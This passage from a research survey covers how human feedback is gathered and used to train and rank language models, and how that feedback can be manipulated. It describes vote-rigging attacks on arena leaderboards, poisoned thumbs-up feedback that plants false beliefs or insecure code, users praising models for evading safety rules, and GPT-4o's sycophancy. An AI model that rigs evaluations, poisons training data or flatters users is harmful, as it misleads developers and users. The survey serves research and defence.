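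*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes one such effort. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants first answered a survey about their backgrounds and how they wanted AI to behave, then talked to models and scored the answers. Each score is linked to the participant's profile under a pseudonym. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data to study models tailored to individual users, reports that the participants were recruited through the site Prolific and came from 75 countries. They included groups of 300 in Britain and 300 in the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

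Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in greater depth. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare the two:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

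Community Alignment's annotators came from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The full group isn't balanced, but 2,215 annotators form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative because they didn't match them on education or region.

Researchers who recruit participants can see which groups are missing and find more people from them. They can also ask many people about the same prompt, which shows whether a split vote reflects real disagreement. Arenas rarely provide that information because users each bring their own questions. Meta also trained its annotators, gave them attention tests and audited their written explanations.

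All this is expensive. Meta's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, wages for the whole dataset would total about $218,000 to $700,000, excluding recruitment and checking. The work also stops when the funding runs out, whereas an arena can keep collecting votes on new models.

Even a balanced group can choose only among the answers they are shown. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues offered answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom, and found wide disagreement within every country. They then put the same questions to 21 models, whose English answers consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included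 one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so someone who wanted such an answer would usually not have had one to choose.

Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values in a single request raised that figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this would help in training, using PRISM's prompts and a language model that chose answers according to a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on choices among PRISM's original answers hardly moved towards those values. When the choices were among the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time. The same language model made the choices and judged the results, so human voters might produce a smaller effect. An arena could still try this without recruiting anyone, by changing the answers it shows.

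## Experiments on training with users' feedback and on manipulating it

Arenas ask visitors to vote, but people also react to a model's answers without being asked, with messages like "that's wrong" or "thank you". Any collection of ordinary chats, including ShareLM's, contains such reactions, so an open pool could gather them without extra work from users. They are worth gathering only if training on them improves models and the pool's maintainers can keep out feedback from people trying to steer those models.

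### Feedback in ordinary chats

The three researchers behind ShareLM looked for this naturally occurring feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations from the Chatbot Arena site. One of them read the first 300 conversations that went beyond a single exchange. Setting aside the offensive and non-English ones left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the 101 cases into five kinds:

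- The user repeats or rephrases the request (37 cases).
- The user asks for clarification, as in "Are you sure?" (24).
- The user points out a mistake and explains what is wrong or how to fix it (18).
- The user says the answer is wrong and leaves it there (13).
- The user thanks or praises the model (9).

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so the researchers gave these definitions to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and asked it to pick out the feedback. On the conversations they had already labelled, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (a precision of 43%). Those 58 were among 101 real cases (a recall of 57%). It identified the right kind of feedback in only 38 cases. Some of the false alarms were debatable, but the definitions clearly helped. When the researchers asked more loosely for signs of satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched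 the labelled feedback.

The method extracted 173,859 examples from the full dataset. If its precision stayed the same at that scale, a human reader would have marked about 75,000 of them. Negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1, which makes sense because users can get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues say about 30% of conversations contain feedback, though 77 out of 223 is nearer 35%. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a figure that looks much lower. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats, and 18% expressed a clear opinion of the previous answer.

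The 30% is a share of conversations, while the 18% is a share of follow-up messages. If someone sends five follow-ups and one is a complaint, the whole conversation counts towards the 30%, but only one message in five counts towards the 18%. The 30% also leaves out conversations that ended after one answer, which make up about two-thirds of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Including them would lower it to roughly 12%.

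Estimates of how often users give feedback differ even for WildChat alone. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) classed 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback, or about 36% of follow-ups. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in over 90% of follow-ups in 34 conversations labelled by hand. That sample is small, but much of the gap probably comes from ambiguous messages. If a user asks a model to label the y-axis of a chart it has just drawn, one reader may see a complaint and another the next request.

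### Do models improve?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 examples of positive feedback. A human judge compared 100 answers from each tuned model with answers from its untuned version, and preferred the tuned model 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time. But the untuned versions were base models, which only continue text, so training on almost any decent set of chats should have improved them.

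For a tougher comparison in the same paper, the researchers also trained the largest of the three models, Mistral-7B, on the same number of random chats. GPT-4 rated this version above the base model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on positive feedback. The positive feedback seems to have added a little, but most of the improvement came from learning to chat at all.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new answers for 20,000 conversations, either from the original request alone or from the request and the user's complaint, and trained two smaller models on these answers. They also tried KTO, which needs only a positive or negative label for each original answer. The table shows their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, WildBench has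 longer and harder ones from real users, and higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original answers with positive or negative labels | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
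| New answers that use the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best MT-Bench scores but poor WildBench scores. With LMSYS data, it again lowered WildBench scores for both models and improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state what they want in their requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

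Most of the improvement in the table comes from GPT-4o-mini's better answers. The second row is closer to what a feedback pool could offer by itself. The labels in that row helped Mistral, a base model, but left Vicuna, already a chat model, slightly worse on WildBench.

Rewarding every answer that users praise can also train a model to comply with inappropriate requests. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising models for doing this. In the LMSYS data, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

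### A reward model built from users' reactions

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on WildChat. They had a language model sort users' reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the neutral ones. That left 186,000 examples, each with one answer and a level from 1 to 4. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because it suggested that the user was engaged. The earlier studies might have counted some of these questions as requests for clarification, and so as negative feedback.

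Since each example has only one answer, there is no pair to compare, and the usual Bradley–Terry training doesn't apply. Instead, WildReward estimates the probability that the user's reaction y is above each of the first three levels, and adds these up:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it is a predicted level of satisfaction, so a developer can use it to compare answers to different prompts.

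The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 69.7% on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer despite distractions of style and length. The best of eight reward models from 2024 scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, though, WildReward scored 86.0%, while the best of the others scored 95.1%. It also trailed slightly on a test of ordinary human preferences. Peng and colleagues think real users tend to complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would explain why their reactions are most useful on RM-Bench Hard.

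WildReward also improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had a lot of preference training. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when WildReward scored fresh answers throughout training, but only to 58.6 when Llama had written all its answers beforehand. This fits the earlier evidence for on-policy data. WildChat's users were reacting to ChatGPT, but a reward model trained on their reactions could still score new answers from Llama. An open pool's data may therefore stay useful for longer if developers use it to train reward models, though one model is weak evidence.

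Both the amount of data and the number of users mattered. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, the ones with ten times as many users produced better reward models.

Users sometimes complained when ChatGPT had been right to refuse, so Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct the labels based on these complaints. It changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, but this made the reward model much more favourable to refusals in general, including some bad ones. On sensitive prompts, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of cases, up from 28.5%. On harmless prompts, it preferred a helpful answer in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%.

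### Meta's experiments with WildChat

Jin and colleagues kept the WildChat users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. They call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI, and tried two versions of it:

1. The model rewrites an answer in light of the user's follow-up, then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original.
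2. The model writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model picks the best and worst of them, using a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats, and the model learns to prefer the best.

Both versions use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model directly on these pairs. Ten people each judged 50 cases. They preferred one new model's answers to those of the original Llama 72.6% of the time, and the other's 74.0% of the time. The original, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a better comparison than a base model because it could already hold a conversation.

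To measure how much the users' feedback contributed, the researchers trained another model on rewrites produced without it. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's originals, taking into account what each user seemed to like. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the one trained without the feedback 46.3%, and the one trained with it 52.0%. On ArenaHard, the same three models scored 21.3, 50.0 and 51.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the users' requests and the training method, and the feedback helped mainly with tailoring answers to individual users.

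The feedback also needed heavy filtering. The first version of RLHI gained 23.4 points on the test with ChatGPT's answers with filtering and 2.5 points without it. The filter relied on a conventional reward model, so a pool of unsolicited feedback would complement ordinary preference data but not replace it.

Data from 1,268 users gave better results than the same amount from 10 heavy users, so variety helped here too. With feedback from simulated users, scores on reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but this is weaker evidence about ordinary people's feedback. The simulated users pointed out the faulty steps in maths solutions, using corrections that human annotators had already made, whereas real users who ask for help with maths may not notice which step is wrong.

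### Rigging an arena's votes

All these experiments use feedback from people who mostly wanted a good answer. In an arena, some people may vote to make a particular model win. The site hides the models' names to prevent this, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. They worked on defences with Arena, whose Anastasios Angelopoulos is a co-author of the paper. At the time, Arena knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings.

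In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, moving one of the top five models up one place took between 322 and 1,236 dishonest votes. But the chosen model rarely comes up, so casting those votes took between 18,000 and 60,000 prompts. A site has a good chance of noticing that much traffic from a few accounts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could rig votes much more efficiently. The Bradley–Terry formula calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still change the rank of the model the attacker favours. The paper reports that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a ranking. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, 20,000 votes raised models by about 10 places.

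The most recent of these studies, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 votes were enough to change a model's rank by two or three places, and 10,000 could raise some models by up to 20. Sincere votes could also distort the ranking if someone flooded the site with prompts that suited one model.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate an arena's rankings grows roughly in proportion to the arena's size. By that rule, raising a model two or three places would take about 5,000 votes on an arena the size of compar:IA, which has 250,000 votes, and about 100,000 on one with 5 million. The smaller public arenas that an open ecosystem would probably rely on are therefore easier to rig.

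The researchers tested these attacks on past votes, not live rankings, so the results don't show how often an attack would get past a working site's defences. Arena already had bot detection and usage limits, and was adding logins and more checks that visitors are human. Huang and colleagues also tested software that looks for unusual voting patterns. It caught careless attackers, but an attacker could avoid it by using the public rankings to imitate normal voters. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past records, the typical gain from rigging fell from about 10 places to 6 or 7.

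Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by models that do poorly overall. With this weighting, the largest gain from entering extra copies of models fell from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose very slightly. They also suggest countering floods of prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

### Planting feedback in training data

False feedback can do more harm in training than in a ranking, because it may change how a model answers everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like any chatbot user, can only write prompts and click thumbs up or down. Two of the five authors, Idan Shenfeld and Leshem Choshen, also co-wrote "The Future of Open Human Feedback", so this warning comes partly from people who want more open feedback.

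The researchers simulated such an attack on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, by planting 200 examples among 1,800 ordinary ones. Training on this data raised the rate at which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in multiple-choice questions from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who checked only that kind of test would have missed the change.

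Adding honest feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Similarly, WildReward's 572 consistent, corrected labels about refusals had a huge effect in a dataset of 186,000.

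The attack worked much less well when the model had to answer in its own words. Even 5,000 planted examples in a set of 10,000 led it to repeat false claims in only 16% of its answers. The exception was insecure code, where 200 planted examples led the model to write a particular security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The effects were also much smaller with DPO than with KTO, the method used in the main experiments.

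A few hundred clicks could plausibly make a model worse for all its users, but the evidence is strongest for habits like careless coding. Hillel and colleagues tested only small open models and didn't test any defences. Commercial systems may have protections that outsiders can't see.

### Which risks come from openness

Closed systems share most of these problems. Their users also praise models for breaking the rules, and anyone with an account can give a dishonest thumbs up. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in GPT-4o as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback.

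With a shared pool, one successful attack could reach every model trained on the data. As with withdrawn chats, removing planted feedback from the next release does not remove it from older copies already in circulation. Publishing votes also helps attackers. In a realistic simulation by Min and colleagues, an attacker who could see past votes raised a model by about five places in the ranking on average, compared with three for an attacker who saw only the public scores.

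However, outsiders can check open data. Liu and colleagues could discover what users were praising, and Peng and colleagues could correct the labels on refusals, because the conversations were public. When a company keeps its data private, users have to trust it to find and correct such problems.

Limiting how much feedback each person can contribute might improve quality and reduce abuse. It would make planting hundreds of examples harder, and the results from WildReward and Meta suggest that feedback from many people is more useful than the same amount from a few. But a limit works only if the people running the pool can tell contributors apart, and neither ShareLM nor compar:IA requires an account. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use an arena differently once they have to log in, so requiring accounts could also change whose preferences are collected.
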